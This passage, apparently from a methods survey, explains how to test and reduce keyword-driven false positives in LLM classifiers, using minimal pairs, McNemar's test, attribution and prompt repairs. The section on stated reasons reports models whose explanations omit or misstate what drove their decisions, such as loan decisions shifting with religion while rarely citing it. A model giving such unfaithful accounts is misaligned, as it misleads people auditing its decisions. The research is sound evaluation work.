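The test needs a class definition that separates settings that affect performance from those that merely mention it. One possible definition is: "A setting is performance-sensitive if changing its value changes average throughput by more than 5% under at least one test workload. Controlling what the system reports about its performance is not enough." Liang and colleagues used the same 5% threshold. Both the classifier and the people who assign the reference labels should get this definition. If only the people have it, a classifier that labels a setting performance-sensitive because writing to a log slightly slows the system will seem to have made an error caused by the keyword "gc".

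The next step is to list words that might cause errors. Good candidates are words from the class description, words that often occur in wrongly flagged items and words that engineers suggest. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for this step in a study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The language model read 30 inputs per task, without the tested model's answers, and suggested features that might affect a decision. The researchers then tested each feature on many more inputs.

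The final test should not rely on the same items that suggested the keywords. Suppose a researcher notices "gc" in the names of many falsely flagged settings and then renames only those settings. Some of them will be borderline cases that the classifier happened to flag. They might lose the flag on a second run even if their names stayed the same, so the researcher could wrongly attribute the change to the renaming.

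The most important test items are insensitive settings whose names contain a keyword, such as gc_log_threshold_in_ms. These may be hard to find in one system. Cassandra, for example, has only 57 insensitive settings in the PerfSense study, and few of them can have "gc" in their names. A larger test would have to draw on many systems. It should also include insensitive settings without keywords, to check whether the model tends to answer "yes" in general.

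The test should also include sensitive settings, especially those without a keyword, such as Batik's BACKGROUND_COLOR, which PerfSense missed. A classifier that depends on keywords will tend to miss these settings, and a test with only negatives can't detect that. Such a test would also give a perfect score to a classifier that always answers "no".

### Building the pairs

A researcher can remove the keyword, replace it, or insert it into another name. Removing "gc" from gc_log_threshold_in_ms leaves log_threshold_in_ms, which is shorter and vaguer, so the classifier may react to the vagueness. Replacing "gc" with "event" gives event_log_threshold_in_ms, which is still true of the setting and about as long. The new word may have its own associations, so it helps to try several. Inserting "gc" into an unrelated name shows whether the letters alone can trigger a flag, but the resulting name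 may be false. A person might reasonably think "gc_background_color" was related to garbage collection.

Because the code and description of gc_log_threshold_in_ms also mention garbage collection, the researcher needs four versions: the original, one with a new name, one with rewritten text and one with both changes. The rewritten text could describe a setting that logs slow backups instead of long pauses. The correct label would stay the same, since the setting would still only control logging. The version with the old name and new text will look inconsistent, so its result deserves less weight.

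In a tool with several steps, what the test measures also depends on when the researcher changes the name. Renaming the setting before PerfSense starts measures the name's total effect, including any influence on which code the tool retrieves and what the developer agent writes about it. Keeping that code and text the same and changing only the name in the final prompt measures the name's effect on the last decision.

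People then have to check that both versions have the same correct label. For a renamed setting, they mainly check that the renaming was consistent and that the new name isn't misleading. Bug reports need more care, because removing a word such as "deadlock" can change the correct label. Ideally, the checkers label each version without seeing the other or the classifier's answer.

Edits often change more than intended. Arcuschin and colleagues had one language model write their edits and another check them, and they removed 42% of the candidate features because the edits also changed something else.

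Using a language model as the only checker is risky. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. In 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of about 20 human judges agreed with the intended answer. Three recent models, asked to choose the better sentence, detected only 9% to 20% of these faulty pairs, while a single human judge detected 47%. The models also objected to sound pairs, which tended to be ones that other language models got wrong, so deleting those pairs would have made the test easier.

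The same problem could easily arise with keywords, although judging grammar is different from judging software settings and 19 pairs is a small number. A model that gives "gc" too much weight may treat renaming the setting as a change to its correct label, and so remove the pairs that would have exposed the error. Tang and Qu recommend using several human judges and sending them the pairs a model flags instead of deleting those pairs.

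### Measuring random flips

A classifier can give different labels to the same prompt, partly because of the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same 200 film-review sentences twice at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its labels on the second run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16%. The paper also tested reversing the numbering of the five labels, which should make no difference. For four of the ten models, reversing the numbering did not change significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did.

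Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs but doesn't always eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested models as graders of other models' answers, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still flipped at that setting. Small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request may cause these flips, according to the paper. Labels also vary when models classify code. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) asked models whether a software test was likely to pass and fail unpredictably, and up to 25% of the labels differed between repetitions.

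Random changes mostly affect undecided cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities directly and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but substantial between 0.2 and 0.8. A set of difficult negatives will therefore probably produce more random flips than ordinary settings do, so the researcher should measure the rate of random flips on the test items themselves.

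The simplest way to get a baseline is to run every unedited input several times. Another is to make edits that shouldn't affect the output. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed only the punctuation or swapped one word for a synonym in 300 descriptions of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. About 5% of the decisions flipped. They used this figure as the baseline for all 11 models, but five of the models flipped less often than that even when names, credentials or phrasing changed. A shared baseline can hide a real effect in a stable model, so each model needs its own baseline.

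Some flips are only scoring errors. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) checked 63 apparent changes in whether a model had refused a request and found that only 17 were real. The rest came from the automatic scoring. If a program extracts the label from a written answer, someone should read the answers behind the flips.

### A worked example

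In this invented test, a classifier labels each of 100 settings twice, once with "gc" in the name and once with a neutral word instead. None of the settings is performance-sensitive.

| | Neutral version flagged | Neutral version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gc" version flagged | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| "gc" version not flagged | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

None of the settings belongs to the class, so every flag is a false positive. The false-positive rate is 30% with "gc" and 18% with the neutral word. The difference of 12 percentage points is the best estimate of how much "gc" adds to the rate, but with only 100 settings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points.

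The label changed for 16 settings, a flip rate of 16%. This rate alone doesn't show that the keyword caused the changes, because DeepSeek V4 Pro changed as many labels when it read the same film reviews twice, although it had five labels to choose from. The direction of the changes is more informative. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, but the classifier flagged 14 settings only with "gc" and 2 only with the neutral word.

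McNemar's test calculates how surprising that imbalance is. It ignores the 84 settings whose label stayed the same and treats the other 16 like coin tosses. If the word had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 14 to 2:

p = 2 × (C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2)) / 2¹⁶ = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004

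C(16,2) is the number of ways to choose 2 of the 16 settings, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. If the word had no effect, an imbalance this large would occur in about 4 of every 1,000 such tests.

Pairing the settings makes the test much more sensitive. If the 30% and 18% came from two separate groups of 100 settings, the usual test would give a p-value of about 0.05, because one group might have been harder. The pairs must be independent, so a researcher who runs the same setting five times should first combine those runs into one pair, for example by taking the majority label.

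Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version of McNemar's test overly cautious and recommended the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here the mid-p value is about 0.002. A common approximation compares (14 − 2)² / 16 = 9 with a chi-squared distribution, but *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* advises against it when fewer than 20 pairs have changed.

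Testing many words requires a stricter threshold, because some will appear to have an effect by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of features. For ten words, this would give 0.005, and "gc" would pass. For twenty, it would give 0.0025, and "gc" would fail the exact test but just pass the mid-p version. The researcher should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

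A small sample can easily miss an effect. Even if every change goes in the same direction, the exact test needs at least six changed pairs to give a p-value below 0.05, so a higher p-value may just mean that there were too few pairs.

Of the 30 false positives with "gc" in the table, 16 remained when the word was removed, so they need a different fix. The other 14 fit the definition of a keyword-driven false positive, but about two of them may be random flips, since two settings changed the other way. The keyword therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 30, or 40%, which is about how many a repair targeting the keyword could remove.

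### When the new name removes information

A label may change because the new name gives the classifier less information. If the classifier sees only the names, "gc" is a legitimate clue, so the 14 flips in the example would still be keyword-driven errors but not signs of bad reasoning. They would be signs of bad reasoning only if the rest of the input were enough to determine the label.

A researcher can check this by giving people the neutral versions and asking them to label the settings. If they can't decide, the pair mainly measures the loss of information. The researcher should report such pairs separately or add the missing code and documentation to both versions.

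Very vague replacements cause a related problem. A model that is uncertain about a name like "x_log_threshold_in_ms" may default to the answer it generally gives. If that answer is "no", the false-positive rate will drop and "gc" will look more harmful than it is. If it is "yes", the effect of "gc" may not show up.

Even a careful study can treat a word as irrelevant when it is weak evidence. Basu and Chakraborty treat the source of an investment tip as irrelevant and replace "JP Morgan's top analyst" with "a retail investor blog" while keeping the company's financial figures the same. Changes of this kind flipped 22.6% of the investment recommendations. Some of those flips are defensible. The figures should count for more than the source, but a cautious investor might trust an analyst's reading of them more than a blogger's.

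### An automated version

UNMASK, a program by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates most of this procedure for classifiers trained on labeled data. They tested it on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, after training both on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and suggests patterns that might give the label away. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example. One pattern checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Of 625 suggestions, 172 remained after the program had removed duplicates and faulty code.
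2. The program counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of an association at least that strong if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, about 26 of the 516 combinations could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A correction known as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted patterns. The patterns must also pass on a separate part of the data, and the ten best go on to the next step.
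3. For each pattern, the program looks at examples whose correct label is not the one associated with it. It checks whether the classifier wrongly gives that label more often when the pattern is present. This is the comparison between negatives with and without a keyword.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
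5. The program measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The change in probability is:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing "not" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 62% to 38%, Δp is −24 percentage points. Δp can detect effects too small to change the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 points and statistically significant.

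The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern in the dataset. The average change is for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
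| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | No | No |

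All ten patterns passed the comparison of error rates on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Comparing settings with and without "gc" could be similarly misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The comparison is a useful quick first check, but it can't replace the minimal pairs.

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label in the dataset, yet neither model passed the test for it. This result is inconclusive, though Ravuru and Srivastava take it as a sign that the models don't use the pattern. They had only 27 edited pairs and estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average change for BERT was also almost the same as for negation, which passed with 421 pairs.

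The program confirmed no patterns for film reviews. In two datasets, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the label, and 13 patterns occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so a review that lost "excellent" still had to sound positive. BERT may still use these words, but the result suggests that it doesn't depend on any particular one when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, which is how a good classifier should behave.

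UNMASK can also find cues that a word count misses. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the ten single words most closely tied to the toxic label were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns also included names of religious and ethnic groups and terms for sexual orientation, which are more likely than insults to cause false positives.

A reviewer checked 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. A complete run on MultiNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees. If an example contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them all at once, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one pattern. UNMASK also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short piece of code, such as a writing style.

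A prompted LLM has no such training data, but the later steps would still work with a labeled test set if the model's token probabilities are available. If they aren't, the researcher can instead count how often the predicted label flips.

### What attribution scores add

Feature attribution scores how much each input token contributed to the answer. LIME, a widely used method, removes random words from the input thousands of times and estimates each word's influence from how the answer changes. Another method, Integrated Gradients, starts from an empty input and calculates how the answer changes as the real input gradually replaces it. It needs access to the model's internal values, which companies with closed models don't usually provide.

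Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well such methods detect a known shortcut, using GPT-2 models they trained to associate actors' names with good or bad reviews. They also tested their own method, which traces the scores of the most influential attention heads back to the input. For each model, they compared the scores of a planted name and a random name in 1,000 positive reviews. Their method and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

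Planted names are an easy case, however, because the researchers knew the names were irrelevant. A high score for "cache" would show only that the word influenced the answer, not whether the classifier used the word sensibly or as a shortcut.

The scores also depend on the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) points out that different methods often disagree about the same input and model, and shows that some favor certain words or positions. The method by Eshuijs and colleagues may similarly give a high score to a sentence's final period if the model gathers the sentence's meaning there, even though the period itself contributed nothing.

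Attribution sometimes doesn't find a cause. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined wrong answers on four benchmarks. On three of them, the attribution scores revealed a cause in most cases, but a large share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis of the model.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it is easy to attribute its answer to the wrong text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating the influence of words the model generated as the influence of words in the prompt. In PerfSense, for example, a high attribution score for "memory" in the developer agent's review wouldn't show why the agent wrote that word.

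Attribution is most useful for finding candidate words, especially ones nobody thought of. A minimal-pair test can then show whether changing one of these words changes the label.

### What a model's stated reasons add

Asking the model why it flagged a setting is easier still. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this measurable by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it if, and only if, it changed the decision. In the "gc" example, the model should cite the word for every setting whose label depended on it and for no others.

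A model's explanation may omit a detail that affected its decision or mention one that didn't. In one test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications, each in versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. Its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Among the responses where the decision changed, only 12.4% cited religion as a reason. In one case, the model cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as grounds for rejecting one version, but in the other it said that the applicant's strengths outweighed the same ratio. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, often mentioned an applicant's background only to say that it was irrelevant.

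Stated reasons do contain some useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then had to guess how each model would answer a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

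gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the similar case wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose not to swerve in a traffic dilemma, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped.

Researchers disagree about whether models have special insight into their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely, because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer and has no record of how it reached that answer. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, and they take this as evidence of some self-knowledge. Their result is hard to explain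 if the explanations are only plausible stories. But they tested whether explanations convey a model's general criteria, such as the importance of a patient's age, and a model could do well on that test without detecting the influence of two letters in a name.

For keyword errors, an explanation that mentions garbage collection is particularly hard to interpret, because the model may just be describing what gc_log_threshold_in_ms does. PerfSense's transcripts could therefore help identify candidate words, but not confirm that those words cause the errors.

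*From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking for an explanation can also change the answer. If the classifier normally returns only a label, the researcher should count the flips without asking for reasons and collect the explanations in a separate run.

### Retesting after a repair

A repair may work only for the keywords the researcher had in mind. If a new prompt tells the model not to flag settings just because their names contain "gc", "memory" or "cache", another test with "gc" will show only whether the model follows that instruction. To test whether the model has become better at distinguishing settings that affect performance from those that only mention it, the researcher needs keywords that played no part in the repair, such as "heap" or "latency".

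The table gives invented results for such a retest, with 100 pairs of insensitive settings for each word.

| Word | Version | False-positive rate before repair | False-positive rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gc", named in the repair | Keyword | 30% | 19% |
| | Neutral | 18% | 17% |
| "heap", not named in the repair | Keyword | 31% | 30% |
| | Neutral | 19% | 18% |

The repair reduced the effect of "gc" from 12 points to 2, but "heap" still adds 12 points. The neutral versions are necessary because a repair may just make the model answer "no" more often, which would lower the false-positive rate for both versions and might not change the gap between them.

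Such a repair would probably also lower recall, because a classifier that gives less weight to performance words may miss settings that do control a cache. The retest should therefore include sensitive settings with and without keywords.

If the repair involved training on minimal pairs, the neutral words should be new as well, because the model may have learned that "event" in a name means "not sensitive", which would be another shortcut. The settings should also come from systems not used in the repair. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this principle to classifiers for malicious prompts. It leaves out one dataset at a time, retrains the classifier and checks which features keep their weight. Features that lose it probably helped only because of how a particular dataset was built.

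Small improvements need the same scrutiny as the original error. Basu and Chakraborty describe a cycle of finding flips, changing a prompt and testing again. In the last round, flips for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 5 in 300 to 4 in 300, which could easily be due to chance. To test whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain, researchers can run the old and new classifiers on the same items and apply McNemar's test to the labels that changed.

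Once a researcher has seen that "heap" still causes errors and has changed the prompt again, "heap" is no longer an unseen word, so each round of repairs leaves less unseen material for testing. It is sensible to set aside some words and systems at the start and use them only once, after the last repair.

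## Reducing the error without retraining the model

If words such as "gc" cause false positives, users can change the prompt, the evidence it contains, the rule that turns the model's answer into a label, or the number of models used. None of these changes requires access to the model's weights, so most also work with commercial models. Many of them reduce false positives partly by making "yes" answers rarer overall, so the classifier also misses more items that belong to the class.

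Researchers who tested repairs that don't require retraining mostly counted all false positives, not just those caused by a keyword. Only a retest with minimal pairs could show whether a repair weakens a particular word's effect.

### Sharper prompts

Wang and colleagues recommend adding more explicit performance criteria to the prompt, which they expect to help the model avoid being misled by keywords. They did not try this, but Anand and colleagues did something similar with security logs. Their first prompts defined each task and asked for an explanation. Two researchers then studied some of the false positives and wrote a second version of the prompts.

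One task was to find exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system. The revised prompt listed typical methods, such as uploads to cloud storage, and included an instruction not to report temporary or system-generated files. The model also had to give evidence for and against an attack, then rate the suspicion as low, medium or high. Anand and colleagues counted only "high" as a flag.

The table gives F1 scores on the condensed logs for this task and for finding persistence (changes that let an attacker keep access to a machine). The last column is calculated from the changes the paper reports for a looser rule, under which "medium" also counts as a flag.

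| Task | Model | First prompt | Revised prompt | Revised prompt, "medium" also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Persistence | GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
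| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Every score rose with the revised prompt, mainly because the models raised fewer false alarms. Anand and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the more specific instructions. The strict verdict seems to have mattered at least as much, since most of the gain disappears in seven of the eight rows when "medium" also counts as an alarm (last column). The two explanations are hard to separate, because the specific instructions may be why a model rated a harmless event "medium" rather than "high".

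The researchers found nothing to clarify in the task of deciding whether a log shows any attack. On that task, the revision raised Llama 4's score from 0.17 to 0.45, left GPT-5 mini's at 0.48 and lowered both Gemini models' scores. These results fit the view that specific instructions help, but they also show that the same rewording can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Under the strict verdict, GPT-5 mini missed two of the seven exfiltration cases that it would have caught under the looser rule, and Llama 4 missed three. The gains may be smaller on new logs, because the false positives that guided the revision came from recordings that were also in the test.

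A prompt can also include counterexamples, items that look as if they belong to the class but don't. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked three models whether Java methods implement a given algorithm, such as the sorting algorithm bubble sort. They added two counterexamples to the prompt, which for bubble sort were other sorting algorithms. With Llama 3.1 70B, precision rose from 67% to 75% and recall from 80% to 83%. With the other two models, precision rose by 7 points but recall fell by 4 and 7 points. For those two, the researchers also used a stricter cut-off with the counterexamples, which may explain part of both changes.

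In a preliminary test, counterexamples that resembled the algorithm generally worked better than unrelated code. Two correct implementations improved F1 slightly more than two counterexamples did, so it makes sense to include both.

The following prompts illustrate how these ideas could apply to gc_log_threshold_in_ms. No one has tested them. The original prompt might be:

> You are a performance expert. A setting is performance-sensitive if it affects performance when its value changes. Is gc_log_threshold_in_ms performance-sensitive? Answer "yes" or "no".

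A sharper version might be:

> Decide whether the setting gc_log_threshold_in_ms is performance-sensitive. A setting is performance-sensitive if changing its value would change the system's throughput by more than 5% under at least one realistic workload. A setting that only controls what the system logs or reports does not count, unless the logging itself would have an effect that large. For example, memory_report_format is not sensitive, because it only changes the layout of a report, but page_order is sensitive, because one of its values makes the program read every file twice. This is the code that uses the setting: [code]. List the evidence for and against an effect on throughput. Then answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".

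The two example settings are invented. One contains a performance keyword but is not sensitive, and the other is sensitive but has no keyword, so the examples don't teach the model that performance words mean "yes". Neither contains "gc", so the retest can still use that word. The word "unless" is important because some logging does slow a system down, such as logging every request, and a blanket exclusion would make the model miss those settings.

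Even with the sharper prompt, a model can't measure throughput by reading code. The 5% threshold gives it a rough idea of how large an effect to look for but doesn't make its estimate accurate. A model may also keep relying on what a label's name suggests even when the prompt defines the label differently, as Mishra and colleagues found with swapped definitions.

### More evidence

Another repair is to give the model more code or documentation, because a keyword should matter less when the input contains conclusive evidence. Wang and colleagues tested this by running PerfSense with some of its parts removed. The simplest version received only the code that directly uses the setting. The full version also received the developer agent's summaries and any further methods the agents had requested. The false positives in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall and cover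 five runs.

| System | Recall, code only | Recall, full version | False positives, code only | False positives, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 73% | 82% | 134 of 285 | 172 of 285 |
| DConverter | 100% | 100% | 57 of 90 | 39 of 90 |
| Prevayler | 73% | 93% | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Batik | 45% | 65% | 24 of 65 | 15 of 65 |
| Catena | 60% | 87% | 17 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Sunflow | 50% | 80% | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
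| H2 | 50% | 78% | 19 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| All seven | 69% | 82% | 260 of 545 | 288 of 545 |

The added text mainly helped PerfSense find more of the sensitive settings. It lowered precision on Cassandra, Prevayler, Catena and Sunflow, where false positives rose from 160 to 222. False positives fell from 100 to 66 on the other three systems.

The effect of the summaries varied widely between systems. On Cassandra, adding only the summaries to the code raised false positives from 134 to about 155 without finding any additional sensitive settings. On H2, it cut false positives from 19 to 10 and raised recall from 50% to 73%. The summaries may have introduced performance words that the code doesn't contain, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether this caused the extra errors on Cassandra. Still, the result is a reason to add the code that shows what a setting does before adding a model's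 summary of it.

Similar items with known labels are another kind of evidence. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models whether each of 600 five-line log excerpts showed a fault. Half of them did. In one version of the test, a search program added the three most similar labeled excerpts to each prompt.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, these examples reduced the false positives from 138 to 49 out of 300 and raised recall from 58% to 62%. (The counts are calculated from the paper's F1 scores and the share of excerpts the model flagged.) On logs from the BlueGene/L supercomputer, false positives fell from 63 to 10 out of 75, and the model still found every fault. But on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, false positives rose from 5 to 17. The longer prompts also raised the cost per 1,000 excerpts from $0.94 to $2.15.

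This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single run. Logs are repetitive, and Patel and colleagues did not rule out near-duplicates, so the model may sometimes have copied the label of an almost identical excerpt. Software settings repeat less, so the gain could be smaller for them. A search by similar wording would also tend to return settings that share the keyword. If all of these settings were sensitive, the examples would strengthen the link between the keyword and "yes", so the search should also return insensitive settings with the same word.

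### A stricter threshold

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold for a positive label. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues asked the model to rate each setting's impact on performance and flagged only the settings it rated "severe". Precision was 72.41% and recall was 27.63%.

They don't state which settings they used, but the figures fit a single run on Cassandra with 21 correct flags and 8 false ones. If so, the stricter rule reduced false positives from about 34 per run to 8, but it missed 55 of the 76 sensitive settings instead of about 13. The added misses outweigh the drop in false positives because the tool is meant to find the settings worth testing.

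Neumüller and colleagues had their models rate each method from 0 to 4, so they could compare several thresholds. Raising the threshold increased precision and lowered recall, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B stayed below 70% precision even when only the highest rating counted as a positive. Many of their false positives must therefore have received that rating.

A threshold works well only if the classifier assigns lower probabilities to its false positives than to its true positives. Keywords can reverse that order. Suppose that, from the code alone, the classifier would give a non-sensitive setting a 30% probability of being sensitive (odds of 0.43). If a keyword in the setting's name multiplies the odds by 20, they become 8.6 and the probability rises to 90%. Suppose the classifier gives 80% to another setting that is sensitive but has no keyword. A threshold of 85% would remove the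 correct flag and keep the false one.

The same problem affects filters that look for signs of doubt, such as a low probability or an answer that changes when the model tries again. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* reports that most methods for detecting made-up answers worked poorly when a surname strongly predicted a fact, because the association removed the doubt those methods rely on. One of Shire and Kim's attack detectors was also highly confident in many of its false positives.

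A confidence filter can remove errors in which a keyword pushes a borderline case over the threshold, but it tends to miss those in which the keyword greatly raises the classifier's confidence. Anyone who wants to use one should first compare the probabilities the classifier assigns to false positives with and without keywords. If the probabilities are similar, the filter should work about equally well on both groups.

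### Hiding names

If the misleading word is part of a name, a program can replace the name before the model sees it. Neumüller and colleagues tried this with the same seven algorithms, giving every identifier in the code a random name without changing the prompt or threshold. Their test set contained about 73,500 methods from real Java projects, of which only 1.4% implemented the algorithm in question. The dataset's candidates came from text searches and people then labeled them, so many of the negatives probably resemble the algorithm or share its vocabulary.

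| Model | Precision, original names | Precision, random names | Recall, original names | Recall, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 65% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

Precision rose by 5, 12 and 17 points for the three models. According to the paper's text, all three lost 4 to 5 points of recall, but its table of results shows a gain of 4 points for Llama. F1 improved by 3 to 10 points for all three.

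Neumüller and colleagues suggest that the original names had misled the models, for example when a method named "sort" did not use bubble sort. The results for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral could also mean that hiding the names just made those models more reluctant to answer "yes". That can't explain Llama's result, because Llama found more of the real implementations and its precision also rose. Llama's result makes the experiment the best evidence that a repair can reduce errors caused by names without simply moving the threshold for answering "yes".

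The repair suits this task because the code alone determines whether a method implements bubble sort. For software settings, names often provide information that the code leaves unclear, and *When Names Disappear* found that models summarized code less well without names. Recall for settings could therefore fall by more than 4 or 5 points. The program would also have to hide every occurrence of the word, including in the description and in the names of functions the code calls.

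In other tasks, hiding names would remove essential evidence. An attacker's program may have a recognizable name, and a real attack could look like routine maintenance in a security log without file names. In a bug report, words such as "deadlock" are part of what the reporter is describing, so hiding them would often change the meaning.

A more cautious approach is to classify each item twice, with and without its names, and have a person check the items whose labels differ. This doubles the number of model calls, but it doesn't automatically discard positives that only the names reveal.

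### Calibration

Calibration corrects a model's general preference for one label. Fei and colleagues estimate this preference by showing the model random words from the task's own texts. To see why this could work, assume that the model's probability for label y on item x is proportional to the product of two factors:

P(y | x) ∝ e(y, x) × b(y)

Here e(y, x) is the support that the item gives to the label, and b(y) is the model's preference for the label regardless of the item. Random words should support all labels equally, so the model's average probabilities on them, written p̄(y), are proportional to b(y). Dividing by them leaves only the support from the item:

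P(y | x) / p̄(y) ∝ e(y, x)

The classifier then chooses the label with the highest result. In the hate-speech example, GPT-J gave "hate" 95% and "neutral" 5% on random words from the tweets. Suppose it gives a real tweet 90% for "hate" and 10% for "neutral":

hate: 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95

neutral: 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.00

The label changes to "neutral". If the tweet had received 99% for "hate", the results would be 1.04 and 0.20, and the label would stay "hate". With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for "hate" from 50% to 95%.

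The procedure needs little computation or data. Fei and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 20 strings of random words, each as long as an average item, and found that drawing the words from about 50 unlabeled texts was enough. The correction improved GPT-J's average F1 by 20% across 24 datasets and GPT-3's by 18% on a subset of them.

The size of the gain depends on the model and the prompt. On three sets of tweets, the correction raised the original GPT-3's score from 47.4 to 61.8 out of 100 without a task description in the prompt, and from 47.7 to 68.6 with one. For a version trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 58.5 to 71.9 without the description but only from 64.1 to 68.1 with it.

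The correction can't remove an error tied to a single word, because it divides every item's odds by the same number. If a false positive had a higher probability than a true positive before the correction, it still does afterwards. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 85% on random words from Cassandra's documentation. The false positive from the threshold example would fall from 90% to 61%, and the correctly flagged setting without a keyword would fall from 80% to 41%, so the correction would lose the true positive and keep the false positive.

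A separate correction for items that contain "gc" would change the order, but it would also lower the estimate for settings that actually control garbage collection. The right adjustment depends on the rest of the item, so it can't be determined from random words.

Calibration also needs the probabilities of the labels, which some commercial models don't provide. If a model returns only a written "yes" or "no", a user can count its answers to random words and detect a strong bias toward one answer, but has no probabilities to divide when labeling a real item.

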